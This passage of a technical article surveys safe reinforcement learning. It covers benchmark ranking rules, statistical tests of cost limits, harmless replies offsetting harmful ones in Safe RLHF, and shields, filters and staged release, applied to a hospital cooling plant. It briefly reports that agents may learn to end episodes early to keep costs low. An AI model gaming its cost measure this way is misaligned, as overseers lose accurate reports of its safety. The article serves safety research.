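| RESPO | State-wise | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
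| RAC | State-wise | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| CAL | Average | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | Average | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |

Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both tasks. On Swimmer, ALGD's return was 9% higher, and its average cost stayed below 25, which may show how much a stricter limit reduces return. The HalfCheetah results show that a state-wise objective doesn't ensure state-wise safety, because two of RAC's five seeds broke the speed limit at almost every step. RAC would still outscore Safe Score Matching at any penalty weight below about 5.8.

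Safe Score Matching had the best or nearly the best task performance on simulated quadrotors and an F16. But when a quadrotor had to track a circle close to the edge of its permitted altitude range, RESPO was better at predicting which starting states were safe.

The method depends on these learned predictions. Li and colleagues prove that a safety margin as large as the prediction error would keep the algorithm from classifying unsafe states or actions as safe. They don't establish how large the error is, and they used no margin in their experiments.

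### Harmless replies that offset harmful ones

The same averaging problem occurs in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is trained on people's comparisons of replies, and the language model is then trained to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost model trained on judgements of harm. Its score is meant to be positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones.

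"Safe RLHF" starts with the strict goal that every reply to every prompt must have a cost of zero or below. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, the method limits the average cost instead and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. Human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful than the initial model.

Averaging is riskier for replies than for robot collisions because a reply's cost can be negative. A shift without collisions costs zero, so it doesn't add to the robot's total budget, but a very harmless reply can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two replies with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second reply is harmful.

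They also tested a model that already met the average limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer. Their method, RePO, counts the cost of every harmless reply as zero, which changes the average in the example from −2.5 to 2.5. Training with this rule reduced the number of unsafe replies.

RePO works like a separate penalty on each reply's overshoot, which is possible because the cost model scores each reply as soon as it is complete. In theory, the penalty can rise without limit, which makes the rule equivalent to requiring every reply to be safe. With a finite penalty, the reward for a sufficiently helpful reply could still outweigh the penalty for some harm. A harmful reply that the cost model scores as harmless would receive no penalty.

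Several later methods still pool replies across prompts. HC-RLHF, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), aims to guarantee with high probability that the average cost stays within the limit. This addresses errors from limited test data, but harmless replies can still offset harmful ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to rewards, focusing on the worst fraction of replies.

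*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. The new model should exceed each level of harm no more often than the reference does, so very harmless replies can't compensate for more frequent severe harm. But the new model could give harmful replies to different prompts than the reference does, and if the reference is often harmful, the new model may be too.

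### The data needed to check a stricter limit

Suppose 2% of a policy's episodes cost 240 and the rest cost nothing. Its true tail cost is 48, almost twice the limit of 25. A test of 100 episodes has about a 40% chance of including at most one bad episode, in which case the measured tail cost is 24 or less and the policy passes. With 1,000 episodes, the policy's chance of passing falls to about 1%.

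No finite number of tests can prove that a robot will be safe in every possible state, so a guarantee also needs assumptions about how the robot and its surroundings behave. Even a guarantee on average cost can be demanding if it has to hold throughout training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume a starting model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. They then require the policy to meet the limit in M randomly sampled models. For a probability of at least 1 − δ that one sampled model is close to the real system, it is enough that

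M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B bounds the starting model's error, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With n = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 490,000 models. A fifth state variable raises this to about 9.8 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover those smaller samples.

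## How should tests rank policies on return and cost?

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms to run three compressors that supply gas for a month. The return is the negative of the money spent on electricity and outside purchases. The cost is the sum of penalties for badly timed maintenance and for supplying more or less gas than customers need, with a limit of 25. Four of the results show how much a ranking depends on the rule used to produce it.

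| Algorithm | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 19.9 |
| CRPO | −1,277 | 25.6 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −274 | 11,461 |

If only policies that meet the limit can win, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first, because none of the other seven algorithms met it. A weighted score can put TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS or SAC-Lagrangian first, depending on the weight. Reporting the whole return–cost frontier means listing all three and dropping CRPO, which TRPO-Lagrangian beats on both measures. SAC-Lagrangian spent about a fifth as much as TRPO-Lagrangian, probably by not supplying the gas, since it had the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failures during training.

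A frontier is a shortlist that can include very bad policies. The policy with the highest return is always on it, whatever its cost. So is the policy with the lowest cost, even if it does nothing useful, like a delivery robot that never leaves its charger. In a power grid expansion task, the frontier includes both DDPG-Lagrangian, which spent 19 and had a constraint cost of 689,140, and CRPO, which spent 298 and had a constraint cost of zero.

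### SafeOR-Gym's three steps

SafeOR-Gym has nine environments from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Two concern batch production in a factory. The others cover switching generators on and off, expanding a power grid, blending raw materials, managing stock, running grid batteries, maintaining compressors and producing liquid gases. Ramanujam and colleagues argue that a single combined number can hide the trade-off between return and violations, so they choose a winner in three steps:

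1. Keep only the algorithms on the return–cost frontier, which they call Pareto-efficient.
2. Rescale return and cost to run from 0 to 1 within each environment, giving R̃ and C̃, and compute S_α = αR̃ − (1 − α)C̃.
3. Repeat this for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The algorithm that scores highest at the most values is the "best-performing" one.

The ranking depends only on cost at α = 0 and only on return at α = 1. The table shows where the ranking flips in the compressor task if each scale runs from the worst of the eight results to the best.

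| α | Highest score | Cost | Values of α won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.9 | 36 |
| 0.36 to 0.60 | FOCOPS | 616 | 25 |
| 0.61 to 1 | SAC-Lagrangian, SAC-PID (identical results) | 11,461 | 40 |

The two SAC methods rank first for the most values of α, and Ramanujam and colleagues name them as best-performing, even though the methods' cost is more than 450 times the limit. Even α = 0.5, which appears to weight return and cost equally, favours a policy whose cost is almost 25 times the limit. In the original units, α = 0.5 sets a penalty of only 0.12 units of money for each unit of cost. The same α sets a different penalty in every environment, because the ranges of return and cost differ. The penalised return in the MetaL experiments used a fixed penalty, which readers could at least see and dispute.

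Ranking algorithms by how many values of α they win also means that including one algorithm can keep another from ranking first. Without FOCOPS, the compliant method, TRPO-Lagrangian, would rank first with 52 of the 101 values, ahead of SAC-Lagrangian with 42. Most of the values FOCOPS wins would otherwise go to TRPO-Lagrangian, which therefore loses first place, but FOCOPS wins too few to rank first itself.

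In the blending task, the winner, FOCOPS, is unsafe and close to useless. It earned a return of 0.01 at a cost of 180, while SAC-Lagrangian earned 524 at a cost of 33,597. With the same scaling, FOCOPS wins at 51 values of α and SAC-Lagrangian at 50. No algorithm met the limit in this task or in the two factory tasks, so reporting that no compliant policy was found would have been more informative than naming a winner.

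### A third method can shrink a violation

Ramanujam and colleagues warn that normalisation may reduce large differences in violations and so favour high-return methods over a wider range of α. For example, min–max scaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, however far apart they are.

Suppose method A exceeds the limit by 50 and method B by 0, and A has the higher return. With only these two methods, they are 1 apart on both scales, and A scores higher whenever α is above 0.5. If we add a third method with a violation of 5,000 and a return between the other two, A and B are still 1 apart on return but only 50/5,000 = 0.01 apart on violation. A then scores higher whenever α is above about 0.01. This raises the share of α values that favor A from half to about 99%, although A and B haven't changed and the third method is worse than A on both measures.

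Removing the newly added method before rescaling would prevent this. But a method with the highest return stays on the frontier even if its violations are huge, so it still stretches the cost scale. In the compressor task, the SAC results help shrink the cost difference between FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian from 596 to 0.05 after rescaling.

Rescaling can also exaggerate differences that don't matter. In the generator task, FOCOPS had a constraint cost of 0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 9.2, both well within the limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian spent 0.9% less money, so it ranks higher under a compliance-first rule, but the weighted score favors FOCOPS for any α up to about 0.91. This happens because P3O, a penalty-based method, spent more than twice as much as either, which makes their difference in return tiny after rescaling.

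Fixed reference points avoid both problems. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) divides cost by the limit and return by the return of ordinary PPO. On that cost scale, FOCOPS scores about 25 in the compressor task and SAC-Lagrangian about 458, regardless of which other methods are compared. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns learning from a fixed dataset, scales return between the lowest and highest values for the task. It also adds a small constant to both the cost and the limit before dividing, because the ratio is undefined when the limit is zero.

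### Compliance first, from Safety Gym to CRAX

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, promising a standard way to compare algorithms, including how well they avoid costly mistakes while learning. Ray and colleagues' protocol uses three numbers: final return, final cost, and average cost per step over all of training. Agents that violate the constraints rank below those that satisfy them. Between two compliant agents with equal amounts of training, one ranks higher only if it has a higher return or a lower training cost and is no worse on the other measure.

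Later benchmarks often drop the third number. Safety-Gymnasium's results table prints violating policies in grey, compliant ones in black and the compliant policy with the highest return in green. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method gets a "win" when it has the highest return among methods with an average cost below 25, and its "safe %" is the share of tasks on which its cost is below 25.

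| Method | Level 1: wins | Safe % | Level 2: wins | Safe % | Level 3: wins | Safe % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 1 | 25 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 0 | 88 | 0 | 38 | 1 | 25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 88 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| PPO-PID | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 88 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 38 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
| P3O | 2 | 62 | 3 | 75 | 3 | 75 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 75 | 2 | 88 | 3 | 88 |
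| CRPO | 1 | 75 | 2 | 62 | 0 | 38 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in 23 of 24 settings, more than any other method, but ranked first in only two. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that it fails to reach high rewards. On the second level of Point Goal, a navigation task, it earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3. P3O earned 64.1 at a cost of 23.4, which was also within the limit.

Part of that weakness may come from a shared training setting, PPO's clip value, which restricts how far one update can change the policy. In a three-seed test on the first level of Point Push, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this setting, had a return of 50.3 in the same series of tests, though it had ranked first on that task in the main results.

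Wins and safe percentages can each make a useless policy look good. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot must walk with four of its feet off the ground. P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every method with a higher return broke the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CRPO all had returns of 0.0 there, which still raised their safe percentages. PPO also won twice even though it ignores cost, which means the limit in those cases was too loose to test anything.

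### Passing at 24.9, failing at 25.1

On the first level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS had a higher return, 37.2, but counted as unsafe because its cost was 25.1. In two smaller experiments with the same FOCOPS settings, the average costs were 24.8 and 25.0.

Close calls like this are common in CRAX, where 33 of the 192 average costs in the full results are within one unit of the limit. Methods that adjust a multiplier push the cost towards the limit, so many of them should end up near it. A method whose true average cost is exactly at the limit of 25 has about an even chance of passing.

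Tomilin and colleagues ran every method with 20 seeds on the first level to see how precise the results are. They computed 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. Averaged over tasks, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, the number used for the main results, it extended about 5% on Point Goal and 30% on the hardest tasks.

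Five per cent of 25 is 1.25, so the intervals for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS both extend well above and below the limit. A method with a true average cost of 25.5 would pass about 18% of the time. The interval for these two costs may be narrower, because the 5% is an average over all methods and covers return as well as cost. With noise of 5%, it would take more than 1,000 seeds to show that an average cost of 24.9 is really below 25.

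When a test reports intervals, a method complies if its whole interval is below the limit and violates the limit if its whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided, as it is for both methods here, and should be labeled that way in the table. For a hard limit, an undecided result should count as a failure, which gives researchers a reason to run more seeds or train with a margin.

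Intervals from very few seeds can also mislead. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Three runs are still common elsewhere. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses three runs with 20 test episodes each, and calls a policy safe if its average cost is at or below the limit.

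### Testing at several limits

A method that passes at a cost limit of 25 by luck is unlikely to be as lucky at limits of 15 and 35. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* tests each method at limits of 10, 20 and 40 in some environments and 20, 40 and 80 in others. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar and distinguishes methods that take the limit as an input from those that need a new training run for each limit. One trained policy can cover every limit for the first kind, while retraining the second makes the comparison slower but still fair.

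Testing a method at several cost limits also traces part of the frontier, as Spoor and colleagues did with 25 fixed weights. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it to 35 increased it, which a test at 25 alone would not have shown.

Averaging normalized cost across limits can hide a violation. A policy that always has a cost of 15 is at 1.5 times a limit of 10, 0.75 times a limit of 20 and 0.375 times a limit of 40. The average is 0.875, which looks compliant because it is below 1, although the policy exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

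### What a results table must show

To tell whether the highest-scoring method breaks its limit, a reader needs every method's unscaled return and cost next to the limit, with intervals and the number of seeds. The reader can then calculate a break-even weight, the value per unit of cost at which two methods tie. In the compressor task, SAC-Lagrangian beats TRPO-Lagrangian only if a unit of cost is worth less than 998/11,441, or about 0.09 units of money. A plant manager can judge that figure much more easily than a preference for α = 0.7.

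Reference returns help show when the top-ranked policy is still too poor to be useful. In SafeOR-Gym's stock-management task, all eight algorithms had zero cost, with returns from −14,387 to 7,599. An exact optimisation program achieved 11,266 while meeting all the constraints. A simple rule that reorders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low scored 10,949, but Ramanujam and colleagues list no cost for it, so its place in the ranking is unclear.

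Along with average cost, tests should also report a measure of spread, such as tail cost. Zhang and colleagues report the average excess among episodes that break the limit. Together with the share of episodes that break it, this distinguishes a policy that goes slightly over in every episode from one that goes far over in a few. The policy that averages 24 because a tenth of its episodes cost 240 exceeds a limit of 25 by an average of 215 in those episodes.

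Results tables should list costs from training and from final tests in separate columns. Ramanujam and colleagues flag a gap between the two if it exceeds both 100 units and 30%, and FOCOPS had such a gap in the compressor task. In CRAX, P3O had the most wins, but on every first-level task except Point Circle, it also had the largest total violations during training of the four methods compared. On Humanoid Velocity, its final policy complied, but its average overshoot during training was larger than the limit.

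*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) adds a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, because an average over training can't distinguish one long violation from many short ones. It also warns that agents may learn to end episodes early, which keeps the cost per episode low. A column for episode length would make this visible, for example when a robot has few collisions because it falls over after ten steps.

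## How should a practitioner choose in a deployed system?

Suppose the hospital also wants reinforcement learning to run its cooling plant, with saved energy as the reward. If energy were all that counted, the best policy would be to cool nothing. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a simulated task with no temperature requirement, and its optimal policy runs zero chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool a building's water. The hospital therefore needs limits, and it has to decide which of them may bend. It can work through five steps:

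1. List the limits and decide which are hard and which are soft.
2. For each soft limit, measure how much return a looser limit adds, and compare that with an agreed price.
3. For each hard limit, block violating actions however much reward they would earn.
4. Test the exact policy that will run, on enough episodes to support the safety claim.
5. Release it in stages, with a fallback controller and monitoring.

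Live tests on commercial cooling systems show where these steps get difficult. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at two sites. At each site, a learning agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The agent used about 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes these tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

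### Which limits are hard?

The hospital should ask who bears the consequences of a violation, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether law or physics sets the limit. Here are some invented answers for its cooling plant.

| Limit | Who bears a violation | Reversible? | What fixes the limit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices at or below 25°C | Staff | Yes, within hours | Hospital policy | Soft |
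| Medicine store at or below 25°C | Patients | No, the medicine spoils | Regulation | Hard |
| Minimum water flow through a running chiller | The hospital | No, the chiller may freeze | Physics | Hard |

The hospital's staff should help set the penalty for a violation, because they sit in the warm offices while the hospital keeps the energy savings. Reversibility also matters, because a cool week makes up for a warm one in the office but not in the medicine store. Legal limits are hard constraints for the operator even when a particular violation would do no harm, because only the regulator can change them.

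Physical limits need more care. Some can't be exceeded, such as a valve's fully open position, but exceeding others damages the equipment. In the generator-switching task built by Ramanujam and colleagues, the simulator corrects commands that would change a generator's output too quickly, and adds a cost. A policy trained with such corrections may send harmful commands to real equipment that doesn't correct them.

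Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on the agent's actions, which it could never break, and 24 on sensor readings, where they allowed a small amount of violation. Software can check a command before sending it, but a future temperature also depends on the weather and the people in the building. They considered it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within their limits.

The medicine store is therefore a problem, because its hard limit applies to a temperature rather than to the agent's actions. The hospital could limit those actions by requiring a minimum level of cooling in the room, or it could install a separate refrigerator that the agent can't control.

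Even listing the limits is difficult. Facility managers could easily say whether a situation broke a rule, but they struggled to write down every rule in advance. Some combinations of action limits left the agent with no permitted action. Replaying past days and asking managers to mark the violations may work better than asking for a complete list of rules.

### What is a soft limit worth?

Suppose the cost for the offices is the number of room-hours above 25°C per week. The hospital tries four limits on this cost, and the plant uses all the room-hours each limit allows.

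| Overheated room-hours per week | Weekly saving | Extra saving per extra room-hour | Saving minus $12 per room-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | – | $400 |
| 10 | $700 | $30 | $580 |
| 20 | $850 | $15 | $610 |
| 40 | $950 | $5 | $470 |

If staff and management agree on a price of $12 per overheated room-hour, the best of the four limits is 20. That limit is best at any price between $5 and $15, so the hospital doesn't need an exact figure. The third column is the slope of the return–cost frontier, which the Lagrange multiplier estimates during training.

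This helps because prices are hard to obtain. Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for their soft limits. The hospital could show people the first two columns and ask which row they prefer. Choosing the row with 20 room-hours implies a price between $5 and $15.

The slopes need to be reliable. If each weekly saving has a standard error of $50, the 95% interval for the $15 slope runs from about $1 to $29. This interval includes the agreed price of $12, so the choice between 10 and 20 room-hours is uncertain. More training runs or longer tests would narrow the interval. If a few very hot weeks matter more than the average, the table should also show the tail cost.

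Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so testing several limits would have taken weeks of real operation. But their design avoids retraining for each limit, because the agent applies the limit only when it chooses an action. The same trained model can run with a limit of 10 one week and 20 the next.

### A bitrate target as a soft limit

Video compression is a published example of a soft limit with a penalty for exceeding it. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to decide how coarsely to compress each frame. It had to maximise picture quality while keeping the bitrate, the amount of data per second, at or below a target. They note that a small overshoot is acceptable in practice.

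A video of a talking head and one of a football match need different Lagrange multipliers at the same target, so a single multiplier didn't suit this problem. Mandhane and colleagues instead compared each attempt with the agent's running average for the same video and target. If either exceeded the target, the one with less overshoot won. If both met the target, the one with better quality won. The agent received 1 for beating its average and −1 for falling short.

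A second version of the agent also penalized data use, subtracting 0.005 decibels of quality for each kilobit per second, roughly the average slope of the frontier across the training videos. This penalty applied only when both results met the target, so it rewarded the agent for saving data even when it was already below the target.

They tested both agents on 3,062 five-second clips at nine targets each, against the standard controller in the libvpx encoder.

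| Controller | Data saved at equal quality | Cases above target | More than 5% above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | 64% | 6.1% |
| Agent | 4.7% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Agent with a price on data | 6.3% | 16% | 2.3% |

Both agents saved data and exceeded the target less often than libvpx, the existing controller, so choosing either over it required no trade-off. These results come from test clips rather than live traffic. They show why the hospital should measure how often its current cooling controller breaks the limits before judging a new one.

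### Filtering actions before they reach the equipment

For a hard limit, the hospital can remove violating actions before the agent compares rewards. This is an *action filter*. Every five minutes, the agent of Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 action limits. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited sensor readings for each combination. The agent discarded any combination unless

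μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for a reading, σ is the standard deviation between the networks, α sets the margin and u is the limit. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest energy score, and occasionally tried a more uncertain one to learn from it.

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 8°C, and α is 2. A setting with a predicted maximum of 7.2°C passes if the standard deviation of the networks' predictions is 0.3°C (7.2 + 0.6 = 7.8) but fails if it is 0.5°C (7.2 + 1.0 = 8.2).

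Checking the action limits requires no predictive model, but checking future readings does, and the model can be wrong even when σ is small. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so models trained on its data often made predictions that didn't depend on the agent's actions, though they still predicted the old data well. Networks trained on the same uninformative data may also make similar predictions, which makes σ small.

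Luo and colleagues looked for this fault by changing one setting at a time. In one test, they moved the chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with what cooling experts expected. The hospital should run similar tests on every prediction its filter relies on.

### Shields around a trained policy

A *shield* checks the actions of an existing policy and replaces the unsafe ones. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built one for simulated robots whose weight, friction and other properties changed between episodes. When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and allows a safety margin based on recent prediction errors.

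Suppose the delivery robot predicts that an action will leave 0.30 metres between it and a trolley, and 98% of recent prediction errors were below 0.08 metres. The shield subtracts this 0.08 metres twice, once for the robot and once for its surroundings. That leaves 0.14 metres, so the action passes. On a wet floor, where errors grow to 0.20 metres, the result is −0.10 metres, so the shield blocks the same action.

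If no action passes, the shield picks the one with the best safety score, which may still be unsafe. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed their bound, and ε accounts for steps where the shield can't find a safe action. They set δ to 2%. Even with ε at zero, this permits an average of 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000, so the theorem alone wouldn't satisfy a hard limit of zero collisions.

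The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulate. A robot that is moving too fast to stop may have no safe action left. In a cooling plant, water flow responds within about five minutes, but other effects last much longer, so a shield with a five-minute horizon would detect some problems too late.

### Planning ahead with a model

*Model-predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of how the system behaves to plan a sequence of actions that meets the limits, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state. It can look further ahead than a one-step shield. However, Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because MPC would require engineers to build, check and maintain a detailed physical model of every building.

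MPC also needs to find a good plan in time. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) tested a fast version on a simulated three-lane motorway. This version solved a simpler approximation of the planning problem around its previous plan, so it could miss a much better route elsewhere. Their method used a reinforcement-learning policy to suggest a new starting plan at each step.

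| Controller | Crashed or left the road, light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| MPC with learned starting plans | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The collision limits did not hold even inside the planner, because Fischer and colleagues let it relax them at a penalty so that it would always return a plan. This is a common approach, but it turns a hard limit back into a soft one. The failure rates describe this planner, not MPC in general.

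In dense traffic, MPC alone also had a higher return than the safer combination (−334 against −1,211), partly because it crashed sooner. Rewards were negative and a crash ended the episode, so MPC alone collected them for only 139 steps on average, compared with 305 for the combination. Its return per step was also better, so early crashes don't explain the whole difference.

### Choosing among approved controllers

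Engineers can also restrict the agent to controllers they have already checked. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. The agent chooses from a table of *gains* rather than controlling the motors directly. Gains are the numbers that determine how strongly a conventional controller corrects errors in position and speed.

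Each gain setting is designed to keep the drone within a *forward invariant* set of safe states, meaning that a drone that starts in the set stays in it. If this holds however the agent switches between settings, even a badly trained agent can't cause a violation.

Tsai and colleagues tested four policies with 40 simulated flights each.

| Policy | Mean reward | Average number of switches | Largest pitch angle (radians) |
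|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | −1,873 | 27 | 0.314 |
| Random choice 10% of the time | −1,914 | 206 | 0.314 |
| Random choice 30% of the time | −2,143 | 515 | 0.320 |
| Always random | −2,353 | 987 | 0.328 |

No flight ended in an unsafe state under any policy. Training improved the reward, while the table of gains kept even random choices within the limits in these tests. This separation is the method's main attraction, because the hospital could retrain its agent to use less energy without reassessing safety.

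However, the proof does not fully support that separation, because it covers one gain setting at a time and gives each its own safe region. A drone near the edge of one region may be outside another, and switching between individually stable controllers can make a system unstable. A proof with one region shared by every setting would cover switching. The random policy switched at almost every one of the 1,000 time steps without a failure, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that switching is safe.

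The method also needs an accurate model, because the controller calculates its commands from the drone's equations of motion. An unexpected load or a strong gust could invalidate the calculation. For the cooling plant, engineers might approve a handful of operating programmes and let the agent choose among them. These programmes would be easier to check than 100,000 combinations of settings, but they would probably save less energy.

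### What do 40 clean runs prove?

If a policy fails on a share p of runs and the runs are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)^n of completing n runs without a failure. For 40 runs, this probability is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

Forty runs without a constraint violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate as high as about 7%. Showing that the rate is lower requires many more runs without a violation.

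| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Counting all 160 flights by Tsai and colleagues would lower the figure to 1.9%, but that figure applies to the average of four policies, three of which nobody would deploy. All of these calculations also assume that test conditions match those after release, so even thousands of simulated flights in light wind are weak evidence of how a policy will perform in a storm.

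Live tests are usually too short to support strong claims. If the hospital alternates controllers daily for three months, the agent runs the plant for about 45 days. Even if the medicine store stays within its limit on all of them, the true violation rate could still be 6.4% of days, or about 23 days a year. Hot days also tend to cluster, so the 45 days provide less information than 45 independent ones.

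Retraining also makes test results go out of date. Luo and colleagues' agent updated its predictions every day, so a model that passed a test one day had changed by the next. Evidence that a hard limit will hold should therefore rest on parts that stay the same, such as the fixed action limits and the building's own safety checks.

### Margins and checkpoints

A safety margin should cover the errors that can occur between a decision and its effect. Suppose the medicine store's sensor may read 0.5°C too low, predictions may be wrong by 1°C, and the room may warm by another 0.5°C before backup cooling takes effect. The hospital should then act when the predicted temperature reaches 23°C, not 25°C. Keeping this 2°C margin uses extra energy, but better sensors or predictions would allow a smaller margin.

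A limit on an average needs a margin for sampling error. If tests of the office policy give an average of 18 overheated room-hours with a standard error of 2, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 21.3, above the limit of 20. With the same standard error, the measured average would have to be 16.7 or lower to keep the interval within the limit. Training with a limit of about 16 is therefore more sensible than training with a limit of 20.

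The hospital also has to choose a checkpoint. Mandhane and colleagues used the last one, which avoids picking a policy because it was lucky in testing. But when training oscillates, the last checkpoint may be a bad one, so the hospital will want to compare several.

Comparing many checkpoints creates a risk of choosing one that looks safe only by chance. Suppose a hospital tests 20 checkpoints on 40 independent runs each, and every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 7.2%. Each has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will show none. The hospital should select a checkpoint on one set of runs, then test it on a new set and release it only if it passes.

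### Releasing the controller in stages

The agent can start by making recommendations that nobody carries out, while engineers compare them with the old controller's actions. It can then run the plant for a few hours in mild weather with an engineer present, and later on alternate days. Each stage should have written conditions for moving on and for stopping.

Alternating the controllers by day also made the energy comparison fairer, because both faced similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller could still be affecting the results, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

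The tests took place as the seasons were changing. The agent saved less energy on hot days with high demand, probably because the equipment was running close to full capacity, which left fewer choices. The hospital also has the least spare cooling on those days, so success in October shouldn't be enough to put the agent in charge during a heatwave.

At every stage, the plant needs a *fallback controller* that can take over. In Luo and colleagues' system, the building-management software could return control to the ordinary rules, and it could also change an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. The two-hour gap in their analysis suggests that changing controllers may not take full effect immediately. The hospital should therefore switch while there is still time to recover, and test the fallback starting from the difficult states in which it would take over.

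Monitoring has to cover changes in the building as well as violations. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it after cleaning. Temperature readings drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. When only one chiller is running, its outlet sensor and the sensor in the shared pipe should show nearly the same temperature, so a growing difference between them is an early sign of drift.

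How often a filter or shield is triggered can also serve as a warning. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting this rate for shields because it can help detect conditions outside the shield's reliable range. In their tests, the rate varied from about 7% of steps in one task to 29% in another, so no single alarm level suits every system. The hospital should record the normal rate for its own plant and investigate a sustained change.

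### Adjusting targets after training with PLS

Some policies can become more or less cautious without retraining. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy that was trained on recorded data and takes a target return and a target cost as inputs. If an operator asks for a cost of 20, the policy may produce 45 or 5. The paper's method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), therefore searches for targets that give a high return while keeping the actual average cost within the limit.

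PLS runs the policy with one pair of targets that is known to be safe and measures the return and cost. It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result for untested targets and how uncertain each prediction is. The upper bound on the cost is

predicted cost + α × standard deviation

with α = √(2 log(Mj²π²/(6Δ)))

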